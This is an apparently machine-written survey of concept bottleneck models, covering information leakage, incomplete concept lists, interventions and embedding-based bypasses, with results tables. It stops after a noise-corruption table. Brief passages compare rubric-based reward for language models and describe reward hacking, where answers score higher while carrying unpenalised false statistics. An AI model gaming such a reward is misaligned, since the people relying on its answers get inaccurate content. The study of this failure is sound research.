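# How models with human-defined concept vocabularies behave when the relevant factor is unnamed

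## Concept vocabularies, rubrics and what it means for a factor to be unnamed

Some image classifiers for skin cancer first estimate whether a magnified picture of the skin shows signs that dermatologists have names for, such as dots and streaks, and then compute the probability of melanoma from those estimates alone. A doctor can check the estimates. If the classifier marks streaks as present and the doctor sees none, the doctor can change that entry and see whether the diagnosis changes. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain the appeal of such models. It says that many networks detect melanoma accurately, but clinicians hesitate to use predictions they cannot check.

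A lesion classifier that relies on a human-written list of concepts, such as dots and streaks, must still produce a probability from those concepts when the decisive sign is something else. Similarly, developers train some language models on a score that adds up written criteria, and an answer can be bad in a way that no criterion mentions. In both cases the list is a concept vocabulary, and a property that affects the right answer but isn't on the list is an unnamed factor. Leaving out a factor can do almost no harm in training but a great deal out of distribution (OOD), that is, on data from a different distribution.

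### How a concept bottleneck works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the two-step design its current name and form. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) consists of a concept encoder g, which turns an input x into one value per concept, and a label predictor f, which turns those values into a label. The prediction is f(g(x)). The design is called a "bottleneck" because the input can affect the label only through the concept values.

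Researchers had built models of this kind for faces and animals by 2009, before the name existed, but neural networks that predict the label directly from pixels soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues tested whether a modern network with a bottleneck could match that accuracy. They used 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten graded signs of arthritis (such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space) as concepts and the severity of the disease as the label. They also used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

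Every training example in this scheme has an input, a set of true concept values and a label, and there is more than one way to use them:

- *Independent* training fits g to predict the concepts from the input, and separately fits f to predict the label from the true concepts. The two halves meet only at test time, when f has to work with g's guesses.
- *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f on g's outputs, so that f can adapt to the mistakes g makes.
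- *Joint* training fits both at once, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no regard for the names. As λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model.

On the birds, the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of test images, against about 24% for the other two schemes and 17.5% for a standard network. On the knees, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard one. The joint model did better than the other two on birds because training could adjust its concepts to help predict the label. A concept adjusted in this way may no longer match its name.

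The form of the concept values determines how much room there is for such movement. A hard value is 0 or 1, while a soft value is a probability or a logit, an unbounded score that a fixed function converts into a probability. Values of 0.7 and 0.9 for "streaks" both mean "probably present", but f can treat them differently, and the difference between them may come from something other than streaks. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats it as established that the concept values of soft models trained end to end can encode information about the label beyond whether each concept is present. The usual term for this extra information is leakage.

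The main practical attraction of a CBM is that a person can intervene by replacing a predicted concept value with the true one, and f then computes the label again. In simulated interventions on the knee x-rays, correcting two concepts cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Independent training gave the best results once all ten concepts were correct, as expected, since f had been trained on true values. When Koh and colleagues gave the true concepts to one joint model with a very small λ, its error went up slightly. Its concept values no longer matched their names well, so the true values were unfamiliar inputs.

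An intervention changes a number inside the model and has no bearing on causation in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. A model can still use swelling to predict arthritis, and correcting a wrong value for swelling can improve the prediction. So a CBM needs only a reliable correlation between its concepts and the label, and correlations do not always hold in new data.

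### Complete and incomplete lists

A CBM can match the accuracy of an unrestricted network only if its concept list is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines completeness as I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0, where Y is the label, X the input and C the true concept values. I(Y;X|C) is the mutual information between Y and X given C, which measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the label when the concept values are already known. For example, a concept list for diagnosing lesions is complete if someone who knows every true concept value for a lesion would learn almost nothing more about the diagnosis from seeing the picture.

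A complete concept list does not guarantee perfect predictions, because completeness is judged only relative to the input. If a diagnosis depends partly on a blood test that leaves no trace in the image, a list of visible signs can be complete and the model will still make mistakes.

For some tasks, the list of concepts is complete by definition. A Sudoku board is valid if every row, column and block contains each digit once, so Skirzyński and colleagues could write down 27 yes/no concepts, one per constraint, and the label is whether all 27 hold. The list for knee grading is fairly close to complete, because radiologists use the listed signs to assign the grade. A list for recognising animals can be incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a vocabulary without "scales", which a model needs to classify an animal as a reptile.

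Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, partly because annotation is expensive (each extra concept requires another pass over the whole dataset) and partly because nobody can foresee which concepts a later task will need. The list can instead be generated automatically, as in a method described in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, where a language model produces the concepts and CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, supplies their values. Models built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and Espinosa Zarlenga infers that their lists lack information that the images contain. The inference is plausible, but the lower accuracy could also come from poor detection of listed concepts, since CLIP's scores may not reflect what an individual image shows.

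### Rubrics and typed decisions

A rubric for a language model's answers has much the same anatomy. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard set-up. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, and each criterion k has a weight wₖ, positive for things a good answer does and negative for things it should avoid. A second language model, the verifier, reads the answer and gives a verdict gₖ on each criterion: 1 if it holds, 0 if it does not. The training reward is a weighted average:

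R = ( Σ₊ wₖ gₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ) ) / Σ |wₖ|

The first sum runs over the criteria with positive weights, the second over those with negative weights, and the result lies between 0 and 1.

A hypothetical rubric for a question about chest pain gives weight 5 to "tells the reader to seek emergency care", 3 to "names two possible causes" and −2 to "recommends a drug dose". An answer that tells the reader to seek emergency care, names one cause and recommends no dose gets a reward of (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the answer also includes a made-up survival statistic, the reward is still 0.7, because no criterion covers whether the statistics are true. Adding a second cause raises the reward to 1.0, even though the false statistic is still in the answer.

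The verifier corresponds to the concept encoder here and the weighted average to the label predictor, because only named judgements go into a fixed rule. However, a CBM usually learns its rule from data and uses one vocabulary for every input, whereas the rubric's weights are set in advance and each prompt has its own criteria. More importantly, a strict CBM cannot respond to anything its vocabulary omits, whereas a language model in training reads the whole prompt and writes the whole answer, and only its reward is restricted to the listed criteria. The model may be quite capable of leaving out the false statistic, but the reward does nothing to encourage that.

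The same design has recently become a commercial product. In September 2026, the company TypeSafe AI introduced Jev, a language model that takes in text and returns numbers instead of text. A developer can ask it whether a statement is true, which of several options fits, or where something falls on a scale, and get back probabilities or scores (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). In October 2026, OpenAI made a similar service generally available for "questions with bounded answers" (OpenAI, 2026, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*). OpenAI's developer guide, *Decisions*, lists scoring text and images against a rubric among the uses.

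Skirzyński and colleagues call these typed decision models and point out that a system built on one is a CBM. The developer's questions are the concepts, and a rule maps the answers to an action, for instance whether an AI agent may take its next step. In *Release* (2026), Willison gave OpenAI's model a photograph of two pelicans with the question "Does this image contain any mammals?", and it returned a probability of 0.0. That answer is correct but doesn't indicate that the photograph shows pelicans, and detecting birds would have required another question. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* advertises answers that a developer's code can use directly, so there may be no person to notice what the questions left out.

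### Three situations that look alike

A missing name is only one possible cause of error in a system with a concept vocabulary, and errors with other causes are easily misattributed to it.

The factor may have no name at all, like the missing concept "scales" in the reptile example or the false statistic in the chest-pain answer. This problem remains even if the encoder is perfect.

A detector can also miss a factor that has a name. In a test by Skirzyński and colleagues that uses pictures of cartoon robots, one of the listed concepts is whether the robot has knees. At the images' low resolution, the detector does no better than chance on this concept. A person with a sharper picture can correct the entry, giving f the right input. The equivalent error with a rubric is a verifier crediting a criterion that the answer does not meet. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish this "verifier failure"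 from limitations in the rubric's design, where even strong verifiers applying the criteria as written favour answers that judges without a rubric rate worse overall.

Finally, every factor may have a name and a correct value, but the combination may be new. If the training set contained lesions with dots and lesions with streaks but none with both, the label predictor has to extrapolate to lesions with both, and it may do so badly. But a shared vocabulary can also help with unfamiliar cases. Koh and colleagues note that concept bottlenecks were historically more popular for learning from a handful of examples, in the hope that concepts familiar from one setting would carry over to another.

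When the true concepts are available, a simple procedure can distinguish these causes of error. The first step is to replace every predicted concept with its true value. If the error disappears, the detector caused it. If the error remains, the next step is to look for two inputs with identical true concepts but different correct labels. Such a pair shows that something outside the list matters, because any rule that uses only the list must give both inputs the same answer. If there is no such pair, the list may be adequate and the rule is more likely at fault. The procedure is easy to apply to cartoon robots but hard to apply to melanoma, where somebody has to supply the true values and nobody can be sure of having looked at enough pairs.

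### A concept that is right and a prediction that is wrong

An invented medical example shows why the unnamed factor is the difficult one. Suppose that a certain colour, which is not on the list of concepts, determines every melanoma diagnosis, and that 500 of the 1,000 lesions in the training set are melanomas. "Streaks" is on the list, and streaks are present in 450 of the melanomas and absent from 450 of the harmless lesions. A model that has only this concept, and detects streaks without error, learns the rule "melanoma if there are streaks" and gets 90% right.

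Now move the model to two other clinics, where streaks and the decisive colour go together less often.

| Clinic | Streaks agree with the diagnosis | Accuracy | Accuracy after a doctor checks every "streaks" entry | Information about the diagnosis in "streaks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Third | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

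The third and fourth columns are identical because the entry for streaks was right every time, so the doctor has nothing to correct. The link between streaks and melanoma failed, and an intervention on the concept cannot fix that. A dashboard that tracks concept accuracy would show 100% at all three clinics.

As the last column shows, streaks carry about half a bit of information about the diagnosis at the training clinic, none at the second, and half a bit again at the third, where the model does worst. A complete list would carry one bit, since there are equal numbers of melanomas and harmless lesions. At the third clinic, streaks are as informative as at the training clinic but indicate the opposite diagnosis, so a modest number of new labelled cases would be enough to reverse the rule and restore 90% accuracy. At the second clinic, no rule based on streaks can do better than chance, and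 the only fix is to add a new concept. The same omission can therefore need different repairs, depending on how the data changed, and measuring completeness at the training clinic would not reveal which repair would be needed later.

Koh and colleagues ran an experiment with a similar reversal, but the unlisted factor in theirs was a distraction, and leaving it off the list helped. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using one kind of place per species, then reshuffled the pairing of species and places for the test. A standard network, which had learned to rely on the backgrounds, misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so during training the concept appeared against many backgrounds and was only weakly correlated with any one of them.

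It helped only partly. The concept error was about 7%, roughly twice that on the ordinary photographs, so the detectors had probably learned to use some of the scenery. Koh and colleagues also warn against expecting an arbitrary set of concepts to give this protection. Omitting a factor is useful if it is a distraction but harmful if it decides the answer, and a model cannot always distinguish the two cases from its training data alone.

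### What a system can do without the name

When a relevant factor is unnamed, a system can behave in one of several ways, depending largely on its design and training.

The model can use a named concept that correlates with the unnamed factor, as the streaks model does. A strict CBM with hard concept values has no other option, and this approach works only while the correlation holds.

A model can encode the unnamed factor in a concept that has a different name. Suppose joint training makes the "streaks" value follow the decisive colour. The value still matches real streaks in 90% of the training set, so it looks like a decent streak detector, and the diagnosis is correct in every case at all three clinics. But a doctor who corrects the value to match the real streaks removes the colour information, and accuracy at the third clinic drops from 100% to 10%.

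The designer can also add a bypass from the input to the label predictor to carry information that the concepts leave out. Koh and colleagues suggested this for incomplete concept lists, but noted that the bypass may also carry information about the named concepts. A person who changes one of those concepts then can't fully control its effect on the prediction.

A model can also abstain and hand the case to a person. The usual method sets a threshold and withholds the prediction when the probability is too close to one half. The streaks model assigns a probability of 90% or 10% to every lesion, so a strict threshold rejects all of them and a loose one accepts all of them, including the ones the model will get wrong. Useful abstention needs some sign that an input is unusual. This is the subject of open-set recognition, which studies classifiers that must also reject inputs belonging to no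 known class.

When a system is trained to raise a score, as a language model is during rubric training, a quality the score leaves out may get worse as well as go unrewarded. An answer about chest pain that lists ten causes will satisfy more criteria than one that lists two, but it also has more places to be wrong. If the rubric includes completeness but not accuracy, training can make answers more complete and less accurate. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up while the answers move away from what the designers wanted.

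## Handwritten digits: missing information carried inside named concepts

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) contains one of the clearest early demonstrations that concept values can carry unlisted information. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset is odd or even, and the model had to decide through two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The true value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image, and a model given only those values could do no better than chance.

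Training was sequential, so the concept encoder learned its two probabilities without access to the odd/even labels. The label predictor still got 69% of the test digits right.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a version in which 3 and 4 were both the concepts and the missing digits, and got 67.3% accuracy. When they rounded the concept probabilities to 0 or 1 before passing them on, accuracy fell to 50.5%, so the useful information was in what rounding removes. They also tried the task with no digits removed. Perfect answers to "is a 3" and "is a 4" should then give about 60%, since they settle a fifth of the digits and leave the rest to chance. The rounded version got 59.6% and the unrounded one 64.2%, so the effect is smaller with all the digits present but doesn't depend on removing any.

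### How a small probability carries extra information

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the detector gives "is a 4" a probability of 0.07 for one image and 0.02 for another. Both values mean "almost certainly not a 4", but the label predictor receives the exact probabilities. If even digits tend to get values near 0.07 and odd digits values near 0.02, the predictor can learn to label everything above 0.04 "even".

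The detector's values can differ between odd and even digits even though it never had those labels. A classifier's probability depends on how far an input lies from the decision boundary, the surface where the classification changes from "no" to "yes". Images on the "no" side lie at different distances from this boundary depending on what they look like. For example, a round 0 and a straight 1 may not be equally similar to a 4.

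Mahinpei and colleagues checked this by computing the first principal component of the images, the direction along which they vary most. An image's position along that direction was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with this position, and the "is a 5" output −0.67. Both outputs therefore approximately conveyed the image's position, which is informative about whether the digit is odd or even.

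Concepts can leak information even when they have no meaning. In another test, with only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, Mahinpei and colleagues cut the space of pixel values with random planes and used the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, the detectors' probabilities gave 92.4% accuracy in predicting whether a digit was odd or even. The yes/no values gave 78.3%, still well above chance, because 100 answers about an image's position locate it fairly well. Rounding therefore reduces leakage, but a long enough list of yes/no values can still carry more information than intended.

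In sequential training this information is a by-product, but joint training actively encourages it because it can lower the total loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. When the correct answer is "no", an output of 0.02 gives a loss of 0.020 and an output of 0.07 gives a loss of 0.073. A detector that outputs 0.07 for even digits and 0.02 for odd ones therefore has an average loss about 0.026 higher than one that outputs 0.02 for everything. A label predictor with no information about whether the digit is odd or even has a loss of 0.693, and with a clean signal its loss is almost zero. The total loss therefore falls unless the concept loss is weighted about 26 times as heavily as the label loss. Even a heavier weight wouldn't prevent this in principle, since outputs of 0.007 and 0.002 can carry the same signal while adding a tenth as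 much concept loss.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the same effect with cats and dogs. Both have fur and tails, so the true values of "fur" and "tail" cannot distinguish them. But a jointly trained concept detector can output a slightly higher value for "fur" than for "tail" when it sees a cat, and the reverse for a dog. The label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two values.

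### Where a missing concept goes

Shortly before the digit experiment, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had found the effect of joint training on the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used. They trained joint models with one sign of arthritis as the only concept, and compared each with a predictor that received the true value of that sign. The predictors given true values had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80 in the grade, depending on the sign. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten signs.

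The independent and sequential models stayed close to what the true value allowed. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only sound option. The digit experiment shows why sequential training isn't safe in general, even though it did little harm on the knee data.

Mahinpei and colleagues then built a toy task in which they could track the missing concept. They drew three independent numbers, x, y and z, centred on zero, and gave the model seven scrambled functions of them, such as x + sin x. The concepts are whether x, y and z are positive, and the label is whether at least two of them are. Now drop z from the list. Someone who knows the signs of x and y can settle the label when they agree, which happens half the time, and has to guess otherwise. That puts the ceiling at 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues put it at about 83%, but their own network got 75% from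 the two true signs, and counting the cases gives the same figure.)

A jointly trained CBM with just two concept values, one for x and one for y, exceeded 90% accuracy when the weight on concept error was low enough. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.999, against 0.875 for the network with the true signs. Guessing would give 0.5.

To find where the model encoded z, they tested how well each concept node (the unit that outputs one concept's value) alone predicted the sign of z. They also tried a model with a third, unlabeled node, hoping it would encode the missing concept.

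| Model | "x" node's AUC for z | "y" node's AUC for z | Third node's AUC for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three concepts named | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.9995 |
| Only x and y named | 0.75 | 0.74 | no third node |
| x and y named, plus an unlabelled node | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

Since x, y and z are independent, a node that carried information about only its own concept would have an AUC of 0.5 for z. Both named nodes carried some information about z even with the full concept list, and more when z was left off the list.

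Mahinpei and colleagues interpret the AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 as a failure of the extra node to line up consistently with z. That is correct, but it may understate how much the node learned about z. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it is the same ranking reversed, and training does not fix the direction of an unlabelled node. With a spread that wide, the node probably tracked z in many runs, sometimes in reverse. But the named nodes still kept a good part of z. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concept whitening, which forces the concept outputs to be uncorrelated, and could still predict each concept from the others' outputs, since uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other nonlinearly.

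### Which pixels the detectors use

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, to see which parts of an image affect the concept values. In the bird photographs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, including when the model predicted the concept correctly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that concepts with similar predicted values often have nearly the same map. Someone who sees only one map could easily believe the model used the right part of the bird, when the same pixels also affect several unrelated concepts.

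This is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. A detector trained on the bird dataset also has little need to use the wing, because the concept labels are set per species. Every raven is labelled as having black wings, even when its wings are out of view, so a detector that recognises ravens by any feature can predict all their concept labels. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) makes this objection and argues for testing on data where people labelled each image separately before concluding that these models cannot learn to use the right pixels.

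### Hard values and lists that are too short

If soft concept values carry the missing information, the obvious fix is to pass on only 0s and 1s. Havasi and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy on the bird photographs and on hospital records, where the label is an early-warning score computed from vital signs. A joint model with a very low weight on concept error named 82.1% of the birds correctly, but it got all 112 concepts right, a strict standard, in only 0.1% of the images. The hard model, which passes on only 0s and 1s, named 79.5% of the birds correctly and got every concept right in 68.0% of the images. When they replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the hard model improved and the joint models quickly got worse.

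The concept lists in that comparison were complete, so a missing name cannot explain the hard model's lower accuracy. Havasi and colleagues attribute it to the detector, which predicts each concept separately and so can assign a fairly high probability to each of two mutually exclusive beak shapes. A soft label predictor can learn to resolve such conflicts, so some leakage compensates for the detector's weakness. The researchers built a hard model that takes earlier concepts into account when predicting each new one. It identified 81.7% of the birds and got every concept right in 81.4% of the images.

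Havasi and colleagues then trained models on only part of the list. Even with the better detector, hard models were now less accurate than soft ones. They added a bypass they call a side-channel, a set of unnamed yes/no variables that the model learns for itself. With it, the hard model matched the soft joint model's accuracy. When they averaged the side-channel out, accuracy returned to that of a hard model without one. They infer that the side-channel holds precisely the information that the soft model leaks. Equal accuracy makes that likely but doesn't prove it, since two models can be right equally often for different reasons.

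The side-channel also gives them a way to estimate how incomplete a list is:

completeness score = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

This is the information the true concepts give about the label, divided by the information the concepts and the input together give about it. A complete list of concepts scores 1. The toy task without z scores 0.5, because the two remaining signs supply half of the one bit needed.

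Lockhart and colleagues point out that rounding also discards the detector's uncertainty about a concept. When that uncertainty comes from an ambiguous input, the ambiguity may help predict the label. Their remedy is to run the detector many times with random units switched off, round each result and average the rounded results. This removed the leak on the digits, where it gave 50.2%. On artificial data in which ambiguity marks one of the two classes, it gave 95.2%, against 51.9% for plain rounding.

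### Measuring leakage

Researchers now distinguish two forms of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga's paper defines them by comparing the model's value for each concept i, Ĉᵢ, with the true value, Cᵢ.

- *Task leakage* means that I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y). The model's value carries more information about the label than the true value does.
- *Inter-concept leakage* means that I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ). The model's value for one concept carries more information about another concept than the true value does.

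The comparison matters because real concepts are often related. For example, an animal with feathers very probably has a beak, and a faithful "feathers" value should reflect that. In the digit experiment, the right-hand side of the first inequality is exactly zero because a concept that is always "no" carries no information. All the accuracy above 50% is therefore task leakage.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-based Methods*, measure leakage for the whole list at once:

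I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the true concepts are known, and H(Y|Ĉ,C) is what remains when the model's values are known too. To estimate them, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both sets of values, and compare their average penalties. In the digit experiment, H(Y|C) is one bit, and 69% accuracy implies that at least 0.11 bits leaked, a small amount of information that was enough to raise accuracy by 19 percentage points.

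They tested the measure on artificial data with adjustable leakage. The estimates mostly fell as they reduced the leakage, and were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, which fits the idea that shorter concept lists leak more. But the estimates depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The measure looks useful for comparing models on the same data, but using it to certify a model as free of leakage would be risky.

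The amount of leakage also depends on how the model represents the concepts, not only on which concepts are listed. In one of Mahinpei and colleagues' artificial tasks, the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy and the model's concept values gave 95.9%. Restricting those values to the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%, with the same concepts and data.

### A bottleneck that was never there

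Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that all this follows from the training objective. Training a CBM requires the value for "streaks" to be good enough to predict whether streaks are present, but it doesn't limit what else that value may contain. In the extreme case, one concept's value could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement.

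They add the missing limit with a *minimal* CBM, which penalises the distance between each concept value and a fixed target that depends only on the true concept, for instance 3 if streaks are present and −3 if they are absent. This pushes the values for all images with streaks towards the same number, which leaves little room for other information. A weight γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Almudévar and colleagues tested this by leaving some factors off the concept list and measuring how much the model's concept values reduced uncertainty about them, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. Their datasets included MPI3D, which contains pictures of a robot arm holding an object whose shape the model had to name, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of things. The comparison includes concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead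 of a single number.

| Model | MPI3D: unlisted information | MPI3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: unlisted information | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2% | 100.0% | 27.2% | 73.1% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

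On MPI3D, the listed concepts contain very little information about the object's shape, and a model that relies only on them gets about a quarter of the shapes right. The ordinary CBM's 99.9% accuracy came almost entirely from information outside the listed concepts. On both of these datasets, embedding models kept even more unlisted information than a network with no concepts, but on another set of simple rendered scenes they kept slightly less than an ordinary CBM.

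The remedy worked much less well on CIFAR-10, where even a high γ barely changed the amount of unlisted information. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is hard when images vary a lot. On the rendered scenes, a low γ cut the unlisted information from 18.1% to 2.5%, yet accuracy stayed at 100%, compared with about 30% for models that use only rounded concept values. The measure covers only the factors that the researchers chose to hold back, so it can be low even when the concept values still carry extra information about the label.

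### Reading an explanation that leaks

For the digit model, the explanation of every prediction would be that the digit is not a 4 and not a 5, whether the prediction is "odd" or "even". Each entry is correct and the list looks like a full set of reasons, so with a hundred concepts instead of two, a reader would have no obvious way to notice that the deciding information is somewhere else.

Mahinpei and colleagues give a medical example of how this can mislead. Suppose a model's probability for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease very well. This doesn't show that tremors and Parkinson's are correlated in the data, because the probability may encode other information about the patient. The same problem affects rankings of the concepts by importance. In the toy task, the trained label predictor made x look more important than it was.

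The forum post *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* found that jointly trained bird models put most of the hidden information into low-entropy concepts, which have the same value for nearly every image. A reader skimming the list of concepts would probably skip these.

Correcting a concept value can reveal leakage, because replacing 0.07 with 0 removes any extra information the 0.07 carried. Almudévar and colleagues found that ordinary CBMs could make more errors after people's answers replaced many of their concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can still be benign, and even necessary when the concept list is incomplete. However, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the proposed conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that corrections help.

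Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using the leak as a warning to developers. If soft values predict the label much better than hard ones, the list may need new concepts or finer versions of the old ones. The comparison is easy to run, but it can't identify what is missing. A poor detector can also produce a gap even when the list is complete, as the bird experiments show.

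## Birds and animals with most concepts removed: extra channels and image noise

A developer who knows that a concept list is too short can add a bypass that carries the missing information to the label predictor, so that it doesn't have to leak through the named concepts as it did on the digits. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested several kinds of bypass on ordinary photographs and on photographs with added noise. The best bypasses recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to a short list on the ordinary photographs, but on the noisy ones they often stopped people's corrections from working.

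### Two shortened lists

The bird photographs come from CUB, the dataset Koh and colleagues used, which has 112 concepts in 28 groups such as wing colour and size. For the incomplete version, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues picked seven groups at random: bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. These contain 22 concepts for distinguishing 200 species, and none of them describes wing colour. The second dataset, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), has 37,322 photographs of 50 species and 85 concepts. Its incomplete version keeps nine concepts: black, grey, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary.

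To estimate how accurately each shortened list could predict the class, the researchers trained a classifier on the true concept values, without images. It classified 87.6% of the birds and 76.4% of the animals correctly. An ordinary network using the images got 71.4% and 89.3%, respectively.

So the nine animal concepts really do lack information that the photographs contain. The bird list is a less clear case. Its 22 concepts would be enough to beat the ordinary network if a model could read them reliably from the images, so poor detection may explain a low score on the incomplete birds as much as missing names do. (The true values are also unusually informative, because they are set per species.)

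### Embeddings and residual channels

One kind of bypass is a residual channel, which runs alongside the named concepts. A hybrid CBM adds unlabelled values, 50 in most of these experiments, alongside the named ones. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this design with a single extra node. A post-hoc CBM finds the concepts inside an already trained network, and its residual version adds a second predictor that works directly on that network's internal representation.

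The other kind widens the concepts themselves. A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the image for each concept, typically of 16 numbers each, one to use if the concept is present and one if it is absent. It then mixes them according to the predicted probability p̂ᵢ:

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ cᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − p̂ᵢ) cᵢ⁻(x)

Both vectors depend on the image x, so two birds with hooked bills get different "hooked bill" vectors. The difference between them can carry any information that helps identify the species, including wing colour. A variant called IntCEM simulates corrections during training and penalises the mistakes that remain. Probabilistic CBMs also use vectors, but a correction replaces the vector with one that is the same for every image.

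The table shows the share of test images that each model labelled correctly, averaged over three training runs. The last row is MixCEM, the fix that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose.

| Model | CUB | Incomplete CUB | AwA2 | Incomplete AwA2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 80.8% | 25.4% |
| Plain CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% | 77.0% | 24.2% |
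| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 48.9% | 90.3% | 75.8% | 79.9% | 17.2% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 68.2% | 60.6% | 85.3% | 67.1% | 64.8% | 31.7% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% | 79.1% | 35.4% |
| Residual post-hoc CBM | 71.8% | 70.7% | 90.6% | 89.6% | 79.9% | 15.4% |
| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 80.1% | 34.9% |
| IntCEM | 73.3% | 72.6% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 78.5% | 36.9% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 78.6% | 35.6% |

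Removing most of the bird concepts lowered the plain CBM's accuracy by 14.5 percentage points and the CEM's by about two. The CEM detected the 22 remaining concepts only slightly better than the plain CBM (an average AUC of 0.89, against 0.88), so its advantage came from other information in its vectors. On the animals, the hybrid CBM, the residual post-hoc CBM, the CEM, IntCEM and MixCEM all reached at least 88% accuracy, well above the 76.4% achievable from the nine true concepts alone. The probabilistic CBM, whose vectors also come from the image, reached only 67.1%.

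The last two columns, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, are less clean tests. The CIFAR-10 list has 143 concepts, and CLIP rather than people provided their labels. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, the label is a combination of eight attributes, six of which are in the concept list.

### What noise does to a correction

The researchers then corrupted the test images with "salt and pepper" noise, which changes up to a tenth of the colour values in an image to their maximum or minimum. Before any correction, no model classified more than 12% of the noisy incomplete-CUB images correctly, although a person can still make out the bird. Interventions are meant for this situation, because an expert can still recognise the concepts that the detectors miss and supply them.

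| Model | Birds: noisy, no corrections | Birds: clean, all concepts corrected | Birds: noisy, all concepts corrected | Animals: clean, all concepts corrected | Animals: noisy, all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 5.4% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 4.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Hybrid CBM | 4.8% | 87.5% | 24.3% | 92.4% | 28.6% |
| CEM | 6.8% | 92.1% | 44.6% | 96.7% | 35.5% |
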